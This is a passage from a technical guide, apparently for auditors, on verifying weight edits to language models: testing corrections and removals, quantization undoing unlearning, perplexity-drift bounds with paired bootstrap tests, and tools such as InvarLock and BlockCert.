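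The auditor should test the edit under realistic conditions, using the supplier's own prompt template and letting the model generate freely until it stops on its own. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers because this is standard practice for question answering and agreed with human judgment better than exact matching did. Testing an edit about one drug interaction produces few enough answers for a pharmacist to read them all.

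Success can also fade when the supplier edits the same file again. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0.1%. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to put 100 corrections into the model in five batches, and success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the later batches. A supplier who adds a second correction should rerun the tests for the first.

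### Keeping the auditor's prompts separate

Because edits often fail, a developer usually tries several layers or strengths and keeps the version that scores best on some set of prompts. That score is partly a result of the selection, so the auditor needs to test the edit on prompts the developer didn't use to choose it.

LadderEdit provides a measurement of how much this matters. It stores thousands of corrections as separate LoRA updates and compresses each one. It first keeps a low-rank version, tests it on a few prompts, and raises the rank if the version fails. Yu and colleagues normally use three disjoint sets of prompts: one to choose the rank, one to set the pass marks and one to report results. They then broke the rule on purpose and chose ranks with the paraphrases from the final test. With 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, the results were:

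| Score | Separate prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrases | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The apparent failure rate, measured by the average, fell from 5% to 1%. LadderEdit could choose only among eight ranks for each edit. A developer who can also change the layer, the strength and the training examples has many more ways to fit the test, so the inflation could be larger.

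The auditor should write the prompts independently and keep them private until the supplier has committed to a file by its hash. If the file fails and the supplier sees why, the supplier can tune the next version to those prompts, so that version needs new ones that differ by more than a word or two. In the two sets used by Yu and colleagues, paraphrases of the same fact, one from each set, shared about a third of their distinct words on average (0.34), compared with 0.11 for paraphrases of different facts. An edit's score on one set predicted its score on the other only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.62.

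Separate prompts can still leave gaps. Yu and colleagues varied the size of their bank of test prompts and compared edits that it covered with edits that it did not:

| Prompts in the bank | Edits covered | Failures among covered edits | Failures among uncovered edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| 65,536 | 99% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

LadderEdit assesses an uncovered edit using the nearest prompts in the bank, which is probably why a bigger bank helped those edits too. The supplier has only one edit, so these percentages do not apply to it. The equivalent gap would be a type of question nobody thought to include, such as one from a carer who lists six medicines. Yu and colleagues warn against treating their audit as a safety certificate.

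### Varying prompts without writing them

People can write only so many neighbouring questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, generate variations automatically with a benchmark called EVK-Bench. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers, its embedding. EVK-Bench works in three steps:

1. Take a prompt about a fact and add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, of the relation (such as "must avoid") or of the whole prompt.
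2. Run the same noisy input through the model before and after editing.
3. Compare the two models' internal states at the last token by cosine similarity, where 100 means that they point in the same direction.

After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL gave the new answer on 99.6% of CounterFact's edited prompts, but its EVK-Bench score was 67.7. For LLaMA3, the figures were 98.6% and 83.3. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks overestimate how robust editing methods are.

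Comparing edit success with preservation exaggerates the contrast, since a method can be good at one and bad at the other. The usual benchmarks also measure preservation. On LLaMA3, the CounterFact preservation score fell from 90.0 before editing to 77.2 afterward, which indicates damage. The score on ZsRE, another common test set, went from 32.0 to 32.8, so an auditor who relied on ZsRE would have seen no damage.

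EVK-Bench scores are also hard to interpret. Internal states can move without changing any answer, so a similarity of 83.3 does not mean that 17% of the answers changed. Noisy embeddings generally match no text that a user could type. Some may also stay so close to the edited prompt that the new answer is the right one, so a successful edit would lower the score. However, the noise can't fully explain the drop in similarity, because the same comparison gave LLaMA3 a score of 74.0 on 5,000 ordinary text prompts related to the edited facts.

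An auditor could use EVK-Bench to decide where to write more questions. For example, if noise on the relation produced the largest shifts, the auditor would add questions about simvastatin's doses and side effects. A low score alone is a weak reason to reject a file.

### When the edit removes something

Some developers declare a removal instead of a correction. The edit is meant to remove the model's knowledge of how to make a certain toxin, for example, or its ability to reproduce a certain book. An auditor can check a correction by looking for the right answer, but a removal succeeds only if the model never produces the old material, however anyone asks for it, and no finite set of tests can certify that. Tests can show that a removal has failed, though, and two kinds are particularly good at this.

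#### Rewording and changing the task

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to remove a bad habit from three models. Asked to recommend software packages, the models sometimes invented names, which attackers can register and fill with malware. The edit reduced the rate of invented names by different amounts in different settings:

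| Setting | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Prompts used to make the edit | 79.9% |
| New prompts asking for recommendations | 65.4% |
| Requests for installation commands | 34.0% |
| Requests to write code | 12.8% |

An auditor who only reworded the original requests would have reported a reduction of about two-thirds and missed that the habit was nearly intact when the models wrote code. Tests of a removal should therefore vary the task as well as the wording. They should also include adversarial prompts, because Liu, Xu and colleagues cite work in which such prompts made edited models revert to their old knowledge.

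The package study also found that several rival methods reduced invented names by making the models name fewer packages overall. Any test that an edit removed unwanted behavior therefore needs to be paired with a test that it preserved wanted behavior, in this case that the model still recommends real packages.

#### Quantization

Quantizing a model (rounding its weights) can undo the removal of knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed this for several methods of removing knowledge from a trained model, usually called "unlearning". In its opening example, the model's retention of the supposedly forgotten material went back up to about 89% after quantization.

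The cause is the same rounding that erased most of Sandha and colleagues' adapter. If a 4-bit format stores values 0.01 apart, a weight that the removal shifts from 0.032 to 0.034 still rounds to 0.03. When this happens across most of the model, the old knowledge returns.

*QUAIL* (2026) states as a rule that quantization cancels a removal if most weights moved by less than half the gap between stored values. This is too strong, because smaller shifts can still change the rounded value. If stored values are 0.01 apart, a shift from 0.034 to 0.036 changes the rounded value from 0.03 to 0.04. If weights are spread evenly between stored values, a shift of 40% of the gap changes the rounded value about 40% of the time. Small shifts are a warning sign, but the auditor still has to run the quantized model to see whether the removal survived.

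Whether forgotten knowledge returns after quantization varies by method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that it returned in every gradient-based method tested, with recovery gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 after 4-bit quantization. Other methods seemed to survive, but they had lowered accuracy on the target material by only 1.6 percentage points on average, which is within the noise of a four-option test, so there was almost nothing to recover. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its removals held at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general performance at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery. Both of these papers tested their own methods, but together their results make it unlikely that every removal fails this way.

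As *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out, quantization requires no access to the training process, no special prompts and no further training. People who download open-weight models routinely quantize them to save memory, so an ordinary user could restore the removed material by accident. The auditor should test 8-bit and 4-bit versions even if the supplier publishes only the 16-bit file.

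Quantization also changes answers unrelated to the removal, so the auditor needs a control. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compares the quantized model with the full-precision edited one on the removed material and on a matched control set. It sensibly counts a rise on the removed material as recovery only if the control set does not shift by a similar amount. It also keeps the removed material out of any data used to calibrate the quantization, because calibrating on that material could reintroduce it.

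The same benchmark includes a harsher test, in which the tester briefly retrains the edited model on the removed material. Any model can learn the material eventually, so the final score proves little. It is more useful to compare the edited model with one that never saw the material and gets the same amount of training. If the edited model learns consistently faster, the edit probably left some of the old knowledge in place. The test is realistic for open weights, since anyone can fine-tune them, but an auditor of a general-purpose model will rarely have a version trained without the material.

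## Testing whether a perplexity-drift bound holds

The supplier's correction may work but leave the model slightly worse at everything else. The perplexity-drift bound is meant to catch this kind of broad loss. Suppose the supplier has promised a perplexity ratio of at most 1.05.

A measured ratio of 1.03 isn't enough to determine whether the bound holds, because the auditor measured it on only a sample of text and another sample would give a different ratio. The test has to allow for this variation, and should do so in a way that the supplier gains nothing by testing too little.

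### Fixing the details in advance

The ratio depends on choices that a supplier could adjust after seeing the results. The two sides should therefore agree on them in writing before anyone runs the models:

- the baseline model, identified by its hashes;
- the text, also hashed, without passages that repeat the error the edit corrects;
- the tokenizer, because perplexity is an average per token and models that split text differently aren't comparable (if the edit changes the tokenizer, the auditor can compare log-loss per byte of text instead);
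- the window length, such as 512 tokens, because a model predicts better when it has more preceding text to go on;
- the number format, hardware and software;
- the bound, the confidence level and the number of windows.

The numeric setup can account for a good part of the perplexity change that a bound allows. Computers round as they calculate, so even the order of additions can affect the result. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's working memory, reports that one model's perplexity in a 16-bit format could vary by up to 0.45%, depending on whether the software processed 64 tokens at a time or one. InvarLock's *Guard Contracts & Statistical Primer* says perplexity ratios on NVIDIA GPUs should be within 1% of those on a CPU. That 1% is a fifth of the increase that a bound of 1.05 allows. The auditor should run both models on the same machine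 with the same settings. Rerunning the baseline under slightly different settings can also show how much perplexity changes without any edit to the model.

Auditors must also choose the bound before they see the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models solve nearly as many tasks as other versions of the same model. It allows a margin of 3 percentage points and states that this margin was chosen after seeing the data. After a correction for testing several model sizes, the p-values at two of the sizes were 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. A slightly different margin could have reversed the verdict, so readers can't tell how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

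Most developers seem to set no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from papers, model cards and vendor documentation. None included a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Comparing the models window by window

The auditor cuts the text into windows that don't overlap and runs both models on every window. For window i, let tᵢ be the number of tokens scored and dᵢ the edited model's mean log-loss minus the baseline's. The perplexity ratio is then

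ratio = exp( Σ tᵢdᵢ / Σ tᵢ ).

The weights tᵢ make a half-length window count half as much as a full one. If all windows have the same length, the formula reduces to the exponential of the plain average of the dᵢ.

It is tempting to average the perplexities of the windows instead, but this can give a very different answer. InvarLock's *Paired Evaluation Math (log-space, token-weighted)* has an example with two windows:

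| Tokens in window | Baseline perplexity | Edited perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40 | 38 |
| 256 | 220 | 260 |

The formula gives a ratio of 1.022, which would meet the supplier's bound. Dividing the edited model's average perplexity by the original's gives 1.12, which would exceed it. This ratio is higher because the second window's high perplexity dominates both averages. The formula is the right choice here because it gives the ratio of the two models' perplexities over the whole text, which is what the supplier promised to limit. But the overall ratio can be within the bound even when one window gets much worse, and the second window's perplexity rose by 18%.

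Using the same windows for both models also makes the test far more precise. Some windows, such as a page of chemical names, are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models about equally and mostly cancels out in dᵢ. Suppose each model's log-loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 between windows, while the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. With 400 windows, the standard error of the paired comparison is 0.006. Testing each model on a different set of 400 windows would give a standard error of 0.035, nearly six times as large.

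Accuracy tests benefit in the same way. Using typical figures for a compressed model, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) find in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, which makes real damage look like noise.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The auditor next needs to know how much the ratio would vary with other text of the same kind. A paired bootstrap estimates this from the windows already tested:

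1. Draw windows at random from the test set, putting each one back, until there are as many as in the original. Some windows will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the token-weighted mean difference for this new sample, always keeping the two models' results for a window together.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Find the value that 95% of the results fall below, and exponentiate it. This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the ratio.

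*Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* uses 20,000 repetitions, and InvarLock requires 800 to 1,500, depending on how strict the test is. InvarLock also uses a refinement called BCa, which adjusts the cut-off in the last step when the results are biased or lopsided.

If several windows come from one document, the auditor should draw whole documents instead of single windows. An edit that harms one page of a drug leaflet probably harms the next page too, so the second page adds less information than a page from another document. *GatedV* (2026), a paper about a modified model design, resamples documents to compute its interval. For example, if 400 windows come from 40 documents of ten windows each, and differences within a document have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only as informative as one with 73 independent windows.

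A bootstrap can't account for damage that the sample missed entirely. If an edit ruins 1% of windows, a sample of 40 has a 67% chance of containing none of them, in which case the interval will be misleadingly narrow. With 400 windows, the chance is about 2%.

### Why the upper limit has to be below the bound

Suppose the supplier's edit has a mean difference of 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between windows. The measured ratio is exp(0.030), or about 1.030. When there are many independent windows, adding 1.645 standard errors to the mean difference and exponentiating the result gives nearly the same upper limit as the bootstrap. The standard error is 0.12 divided by the square root of the number of windows.

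| | 400 windows | 40 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0060 | 0.0190 |
| Upper limit, mean difference | 0.0399 | 0.0612 |
| Upper limit, ratio | 1.041 | 1.063 |
| Lower limit, ratio | 1.020 | 0.999 |
| Result for a bound of 1.05 | Pass | Inconclusive |

With 400 windows, the data rule out a ratio as high as 1.05, so the file passes. With 40, the measured ratio is the same, but a true ratio of 1.06 is still plausible, so the auditor can't say whether the file meets the bound. The auditor could conclude that the file breaks the bound only if the lower limit on the ratio were above 1.05.

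This is a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluating prediction models, describes the general version, which compares a candidate model with a reference model on the same data. The auditor assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse and accepts it only if the data show otherwise. The supplier therefore has to prove that the file is acceptable, which is harder with a small test. A file with a true ratio of exactly 1.05 passes about 5% of the time under the upper-limit rule, compared with about half the time if the auditor looked only at the measured ratio.

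Developers often report instead that they found "no significant difference". This approach starts from the opposite assumption, that the edit did no harm, so a smaller test is more likely to give a reassuring result. In the example, 40 windows give a one-sided p-value of 0.057. A supplier could truthfully report no significant deterioration at the 5% level, and a rule based on significance would clear the file, even though the data are compatible with a 6% rise in perplexity. With the stronger evidence from 400 windows, the same rule would reject the file because the deterioration is highly significant, even though the data show that the rise is smaller than 5%.

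Significance tests serve a different purpose, which is to detect deterioration. Kübler and colleagues designed one that could confirm an accuracy loss as small as 0.3%. If such a test finds no deterioration, the developer still needs to show that the evaluation was large enough to detect it. Singh's data suggest that evaluations are often too small. In 309 comparisons between Llama-3.1 models and one vendor's compressed versions, 17% of the evaluations could establish that accuracy had changed by less than 2 percentage points, 6% detected a difference, and about 78% could do neither.

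An auditor can test more windows after an inconclusive result, but adding windows until the file passes gives it a new chance to pass by luck each time. One solution is to plan for two looks at the data and use a 97.5% limit at both. With the 400 windows above, this raises the upper limit only from 1.041 to 1.043.

### How many windows to test

The auditor can work out a sensible number of windows from the passing rule. Let B be the bound, n the number of windows, σ the standard deviation of the differences between windows, and δ the true mean difference, which nobody knows. The file passes if

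measured mean difference + 1.645 σ/√n < ln B.

The measured difference varies around δ with a standard error of σ/√n. If δ is exactly 1.645 standard errors below ln B, the measured difference is too high about half the time, and an acceptable file fails. For the file to pass 80% of the time, δ must be a further 0.842 standard errors below:

ln B − δ ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) σ/√n.

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ( 2.49 σ / (ln B − δ) )².

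For a bound of 1.05 and σ = 0.12, this means:

| True mean difference | True ratio | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 38 |
| 0.020 | 1.020 | 108 |
| 0.030 | 1.030 | 253 |
| 0.040 | 1.041 | 1,153 |
| 0.045 | 1.046 | about 6,200 |

The number of windows needed rises steeply as the true ratio approaches the bound. A supplier whose edit drifts by 4.6% would do better to improve the edit than to test it on 6,200 windows. The smallest counts in the table are too low, because 38 windows could easily miss rare damage. Correlated windows raise all the counts, by a factor of 5.5 in the earlier example with ten windows per document.

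The auditor can estimate σ from a small trial on separate text. This is necessary because Singh publishes sample sizes for eleven families of accuracy benchmarks but none for perplexity. The published sizes also seem too small to give the stated 80% power. Singh's test has to rule out both a loss and a gain, but the sample-size formula accounts for only one of these. If the two models are truly equal, each half of the test passes 80% of the time, but both pass together only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 39% more questions. A drift bound avoids this problem because the supplier doesn't need to rule out an improvement.

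### InvarLock, a working implementation

InvarLock carries out most of this procedure. The user supplies the two models, and the software runs the baseline, runs the edited model on the same windows, and reports the ratio with its confidence interval. In the settings meant for releases, it stops if any windows overlap or are unpaired. The latest version appears to be 0.8.0, and this description relies on the project's own claims.

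The two supported levels of strictness have these settings, according to InvarLock's *Tier Policy Catalog (runtime tiers.yaml)*:

| | Balanced | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the perplexity ratio | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Limit with tolerance | 1.102 | 1.052 |
| Minimum windows (preview + final) | 180 + 180 | 220 + 220 |
| Minimum bootstrap repetitions | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Matrices that may exceed the size check | 5 | 3 |

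Each run has a preview set and a final set of windows, and the edited model's perplexity on the two may differ by no more than about 5%. A stricter release profile requires 400 windows in each set and about 3,200 repetitions.

InvarLock adds the tolerance of 0.002 so that a file near the limit doesn't pass in one run and fail in the next. This mostly moves the problem to files near 1.052. The documentation is also inconsistent about where the tolerance applies. *Guard Contracts & Statistical Primer* adds it to the limit for both the measured ratio and the upper confidence limit, while the catalogue compares the upper confidence limit with the plain 1.05. A file with an upper confidence limit of 1.051 would therefore pass under the first description and fail under the second. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by comparing the report's upper confidence limit with the bound the supplier promised.

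#### Are the window counts large enough?

InvarLock's *Tier v1.0 Calibration (Pilot + Method)* bases its settings on trials with GPT-2 small and BERT base in November 2025. Both are old models with little more than 100 million weights each, while the supplier's model has 8 billion. In the GPT-2 trials, the project aimed for a confidence interval of ±0.001 on the mean difference. Reaching that width with 400 windows requires a standard deviation of about 0.01 between windows, one-twelfth of the figure in our example.

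The window counts may therefore be too small for an edit whose effects vary more between windows. If the supplier's edit has a true mean difference of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.12, a test with 220 windows and a one-sided 95% limit would pass it only about three times in four. Having too few windows makes the test more likely to reject an acceptable file but no more likely to accept a bad one, so it is mainly a problem for the supplier.

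InvarLock's published evidence still covers only GPT-2 and BERT models. InvarLock ships trial settings for newer families, including Mistral 7B and several Qwen models, but does not include them in its published basis until someone attaches supporting results.

#### Checks on the weights and the worst windows

InvarLock doesn't rely on the average ratio alone. It blocks a file that contains infinite or undefined numbers, or whose tokenizer doesn't fit the model, and it aborts if perplexity doubles. It then makes two checks for instability:

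- It estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and compares this with matrices of the same type in the baseline. A matrix that falls too far outside the usual range counts as a breach.
- It runs sample text through the model and measures the strongest outliers in the internal activity. The file fails if these grow by more than 1% in any family of components.

The first check is a weak test of the supplier's edit. The supplier changed only one matrix, so the edit can cause at most one breach, however large the change. The balanced level allows five breaches and the conservative level three, so a single breach produces only a warning. The check on internal activity might still catch the edit.

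Another component can rescale parts of the model if doing so would improve its predictions. The auditor should confirm in the report that this component stayed off. If it was on, the results describe a repaired version of the model, not the file the supplier wants to publish.

By default, InvarLock only warns when the worst windows fail its check, but this check deserves more attention. InvarLock finds the log-loss difference that 95% of windows stay below and compares it with a maximum, for which the catalogue gives 0.20 as an example. If the differences in our example follow a normal distribution, the 95% value is about 0.23, so perplexity rises by at least 25% in one window out of twenty, even though the file comfortably passes the main test. For a pharmacy model, the auditor should read those windows, since they could all be about statins.

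#### What InvarLock leaves out

InvarLock's results apply only to the text it tested and don't guarantee accuracy on any task. It does not check for toxic or biased content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or alignment failures. Its stated scope also excludes unrelated retraining, unfamiliar architectures and the security of the system where the model runs. The InvarLock paper *Edit‑agnostic robustness certificates for weight edits*, which describes an earlier version, called the output a certificate. The current documentation calls it a report, which is less likely to mislead a customer.

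### Choosing the limit

Nobody has shown that a perplexity ratio of 1.04 is safe and one of 1.06 is harmful. InvarLock's catalogue lists the ratio limit as a design choice rather than a setting that comes from trials. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, so a limit of 1.05 lets this mean fall by just under 5%.

Researchers who develop edits sometimes accept much more drift. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that makes models less willing to lie or write sexist content when told to. The method rescales 4% of the weights in each edited matrix. The researchers considered only settings that kept perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, below 1.15 times the unedited model's.

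The edits to reduce sexism cut the average rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. They also raised perplexity to between 1.04 and 1.14 times the original value and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. A limit of 1.15 allows nearly three times as much drift in log-loss as a limit of 1.05. An edit with a perplexity ratio of 1.14 would also fail InvarLock's balanced level.

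The looser limit is reasonable for discarding unusable settings during a search, but it would be a poor release rule. Stronger edits usually do more damage, so a developer who looks for the strongest effect under a cap will tend to end up near the cap. As with the test prompts, the auditor needs text that played no part in choosing the edit.

The limit should depend on what the edit is for. Losing 5 points on MMLU may be acceptable if the edit greatly reduces sexist answers or lets the model fit on a cheap computer. That loss would be far too large for an edit that corrects one drug interaction, so our supplier should promise a limit closer to 1.01. With σ = 0.12 and no true drift, testing that limit takes about 900 windows, but a small edit will usually vary less between windows and need fewer.

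### Choosing the text

WikiText-2 is a particularly bad choice for the supplier, although it is a convenient default and InvarLock's own examples use it. ROME limits its side effects on text that resembles Wikipedia, so a test on Wikipedia articles would measure the edit on the kind of text it is designed to disturb least. The text is also public, so an editor could fine-tune a model on it and hide damage to the model's performance on other text.

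Even with good sources, the mixture largely decides the result. Suppose the supplier's overall ratio of 1.03 came from these three kinds of text:

| Text | Share of tokens | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles in English | 80% | 1.01 |
| Drug leaflets in English | 15% | 1.06 |
| Drug leaflets in Spanish | 5% | 1.30 |
| All text together | 100% | 1.03 |

The file would meet a bound of 1.05 even though it had become much worse at predicting Spanish leaflets. If each kind of text had an equal share, the same file's overall ratio would be 1.12, above the bound. A supplier who controls the mixture can therefore often choose whether a file meets the bound.

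These numbers are invented, and InvarLock's documentation has no measurements of drift by subject or language. But Singh's data on compressed models show that an edit's effects can depend heavily on the material. Compression changed 14% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right on a typical set of MMLU questions, compared with 4.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The auditor should therefore report a ratio and an upper limit for each domain and language that matters to the model's users. For a pharmacy model, the domains might include leaflets, prescribing guidelines and customers' questions, in every language the pharmacies' customers use. If there is too little text in one of the languages, the auditor should report that the bound is untested for that language.

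The simplest rule is that the file must pass in every group. The auditor can keep a 95% limit for each group, because this rule doesn't make a bad file more likely to pass by luck. However, a good file becomes more likely to fail. If there are ten independent groups and a good file has a 90% chance of passing in each, it passes in all ten only 35% of the time. To raise that overall chance to 90%, the example edit would need about 640 windows per group instead of 350. This is still little work, because scoring a window takes only one run of each model and nobody has to mark the answers.

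Even a finely sorted sample leaves some inputs untested, and bounds derived from the weights are meant to cover those. A low ratio in some domain doesn't prove that the model's advice there is still correct, because perplexity can miss errors.

### Keeping the same baseline

The supplier will probably publish more than one correction, and small increases in perplexity compound across releases. Comparing each new version only with its predecessor, which customers already have, can therefore miss a large total increase. If each of ten successive releases has 1.04 times the perplexity of the one before, every release meets a bound of 1.05, but the tenth has 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48 times the perplexity of the original model.

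This is the worst case, in which every edit does similar damage and none of it cancels. But damage does build up in practice. Li and Chu (2025) report that models get significantly worse at both learning new facts and retaining old ones as the number of edits grows.

The auditor should therefore compare every release with the original, unedited model. For the perplexity to stay within 1.05 times the original's after ten releases, each release can add only about 0.5% on average. A comparison with the previous version still helps find which edit caused a problem, but it shouldn't determine whether the file passes.

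The supplier may eventually have a good reason to change the baseline, such as a move to a newer open-weight model. It should then announce the change and test the new baseline against the old one for the pharmacies' purposes. Otherwise, a supplier that had used up its allowance could declare its latest release the new baseline and start again from 1.00.

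## Mathematical guarantees about edited weights

A perplexity test covers only text that resembles its sample. The supplier has the weights of both models and might prefer to use them to prove that the bound also holds for untested text. No published method seems able to give a useful proof of this kind for a model with 8 billion weights. Some narrower guarantees do hold, but developers may overstate them.

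### From output scores to perplexity

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. If zⱼ is the logit of token j and y is the token that actually comes next, the log-loss is

loss = ln( Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ) − z_y.

Suppose we could prove that an edit moves no logit by more than d. A bound on perplexity follows in three steps:

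1. Each exp(zⱼ) grows by a factor of at most exp(d), so their sum does too, and the first term rises by at most d.
2. The logit z_y falls by at most d, and subtracting a smaller number adds at most d to the loss.
3. The log-loss therefore rises by at most 2d at every position, and so does its mean over any text. Exponentiating gives a perplexity ratio of at most exp(2d).

With d = 0.01, the ratio can't exceed exp(0.02), or 1.0202. Guaranteeing a ratio of at most 1.05 requires d ≤ 0.0244, and guaranteeing at most 1.01 requires d to be no more than about 0.005.

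These limits are pessimistic. The loss rises by almost 2d only if the right token's logit falls by d, every other logit rises by d, and the model had given the right token a low probability. If that probability was 0.5, a d of 0.01 raises the loss by at most about 0.01.

A small d also can't hold for every input if the edit works. Suppose the correction raises the probability of "clarithromycin" after the edited prompt from 1% to 90%. The odds go from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. Moving each logit by at most d can change a token's odds by a factor of at most exp(2d), so at least one logit must have moved by 3.4 or more. The supplier would therefore need a proof that covers only inputs outside the declared scope. Such a proof requires a mathematical description of those inputs, but the scope is an English sentence about simvastatin and clarithromycin.

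### How a small change can grow

The next problem is to find d from the weights. The first step, bounding the change in the MLP block's output, is easy for the supplier's edit, which changes one matrix. ROME shifts that matrix's output in proportion to the overlap between the input key and the edited key. Models of this type normalize the input to each MLP block, which limits the length of a key. The auditor can therefore calculate an upper bound, ε, on the size of the change for any input.

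The changed output then passes through all the later blocks, which can enlarge the difference. A block's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which the block can stretch the distance between two inputs, so inputs a distance r apart produce outputs at most L × r apart.

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a theorem that combines these numbers. Take two models with n blocks each, numbered from 0. Given the same input, the two versions of block i produce outputs at most εᵢ apart, and neither version stretches differences by more than Lᵢ. The models' final internal states are then at most this far apart:

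Σᵢ εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × Lₙ₋₁.

To see why, let eᵢ be the distance between the two states that enter block i. The block can stretch this distance to at most Lᵢeᵢ, and the difference between its two versions can add at most εᵢ, so eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ + εᵢ. Applying this from the first block to the last gives the formula. Andric also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every logical step.

The supplier changed one block, so only one ε differs from zero. Even so, the later constants multiply. In a model with 22 blocks, a change could grow by up to these factors:

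| Edited block | Blocks after it | Growth if L = 1.1 | Growth if L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 7.4 | 4,988 |
| Eleventh | 11 | 2.9 | 86 |
| Last | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output layer then computes each logit by multiplying the final state by a vector for that token. If those vectors had length 1 and L were 1.5, a d of 0.01 would require the change in the first block to be smaller than about 0.000002. Rounding to 16 bits inside the model normally causes larger changes than that.

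The formula assumes that every block amplifies the difference as much as possible. An actual edit will usually do much less damage, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

### What BlockCert certifies

BlockCert copies blocks out of a model into an explicit, simple format and records how closely each copy matches the original. Its certificate for a block is a structured text file that contains:

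- the model's name, the block's number, a description of the prompts and the pass marks;
- the largest and the mean error in the copy's output over the tokens of those prompts;
- the share of tokens with an output error below a threshold such as 0.01;
- the share of tokens for which attention masks and other yes-or-no choices match exactly;
- the share of the original log-loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes;
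- SHA-256 hashes of the stored weights and other data;
- a verdict on whether the block passed.

Anyone with these files can run a verifier that checks the hashes, recomputes the errors and confirms the verdict. A certificate for the whole model lists the block certificates and compares perplexity.

Andric tried this on three models:

| Model | Blocks copied | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | The first, then a range of others | 2 in the basic test |
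| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | All 22 | 4 short ones (90 tokens) and 10 more varied ones (251 tokens) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | The same as for TinyLlama |

The ten varied prompts include legal contracts, poetry, code and text about safety. In TinyLlama's worst block, the output error stayed below the threshold for about 94.5% of tokens on average, just above the 94% pass mark. On a prompt with several safety-related phrases, this share fell to about 91%.

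Andric replaced all of TinyLlama's blocks with copies containing the original weights, and perplexity on the ten prompts was 253.1618 both before and after, with a difference of about 0.00006. Because Andric did no fitting, pruning or compression, the only errors come from running the same numbers through different software. The result shows that the copying works, but it provides no evidence for a bound on how far an edited model drifts.

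The attempt to apply the theorem to TinyLlama shows a large gap between its bound and the measured growth. Andric calculated upper bounds of about 160,000 to 600,000 on the Lipschitz constants of five blocks. In one experiment, an edit moved the output of block 15 by up to 4.26 and the final state by up to 42.23. The change therefore grew about tenfold over the last six blocks, or by a factor of roughly 1.5 per block. If all six have constants of at least 160,000, the theorem's bound on this growth exceeds a factor of 10³¹.

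The theorem also needs an error bound ε that holds for every input, but BlockCert measures ε on only a few hundred tokens. For those tokens, an auditor can run both models and measure the difference in their outputs without using the theorem.

Andric describes the certificates as evidence about the prompts used, with no guarantee for unseen inputs, and assumes that whole models have the Lipschitz property. He also warns that an explicit copy of a block doesn't explain what the block does, and that much larger models would need more engineering. Copying five TinyLlama blocks took about 30 seconds on a laptop-class machine.

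#### Certified edits in outline

BlockCert only outlines how to certify an edit. Its example scales the output of one TinyLlama MLP block to about a third of its normal strength to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. The edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful prompts, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. Responses counted as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry." Similar changes to three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B did not change how often it refused either kind of prompt.

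The certificate for this edit records the change, a hash of the prompts, and the scores before and after. Our supplier could usefully publish a similar record so that others can repeat the test, but it would only cover results on 24 prompts.

### Edits to the output layer

An edit that changes only the output layer avoids the growth problem, because no later block can enlarge the change. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses this to certify very large families of edits at once.

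The method starts from the margin, the gap between the highest logit and each competitor's. For each token, it multiplies the largest permitted change to each editable weight by the largest activation that weight can receive, then adds up the results. If the totals for the leading token and a competitor add up to less than the gap between them, no permitted combination of edits can put the competitor ahead. For example, if "take" leads "swallow" by 0.5 and their totals are 0.1 and 0.2, "take" stays ahead under any permitted edits.

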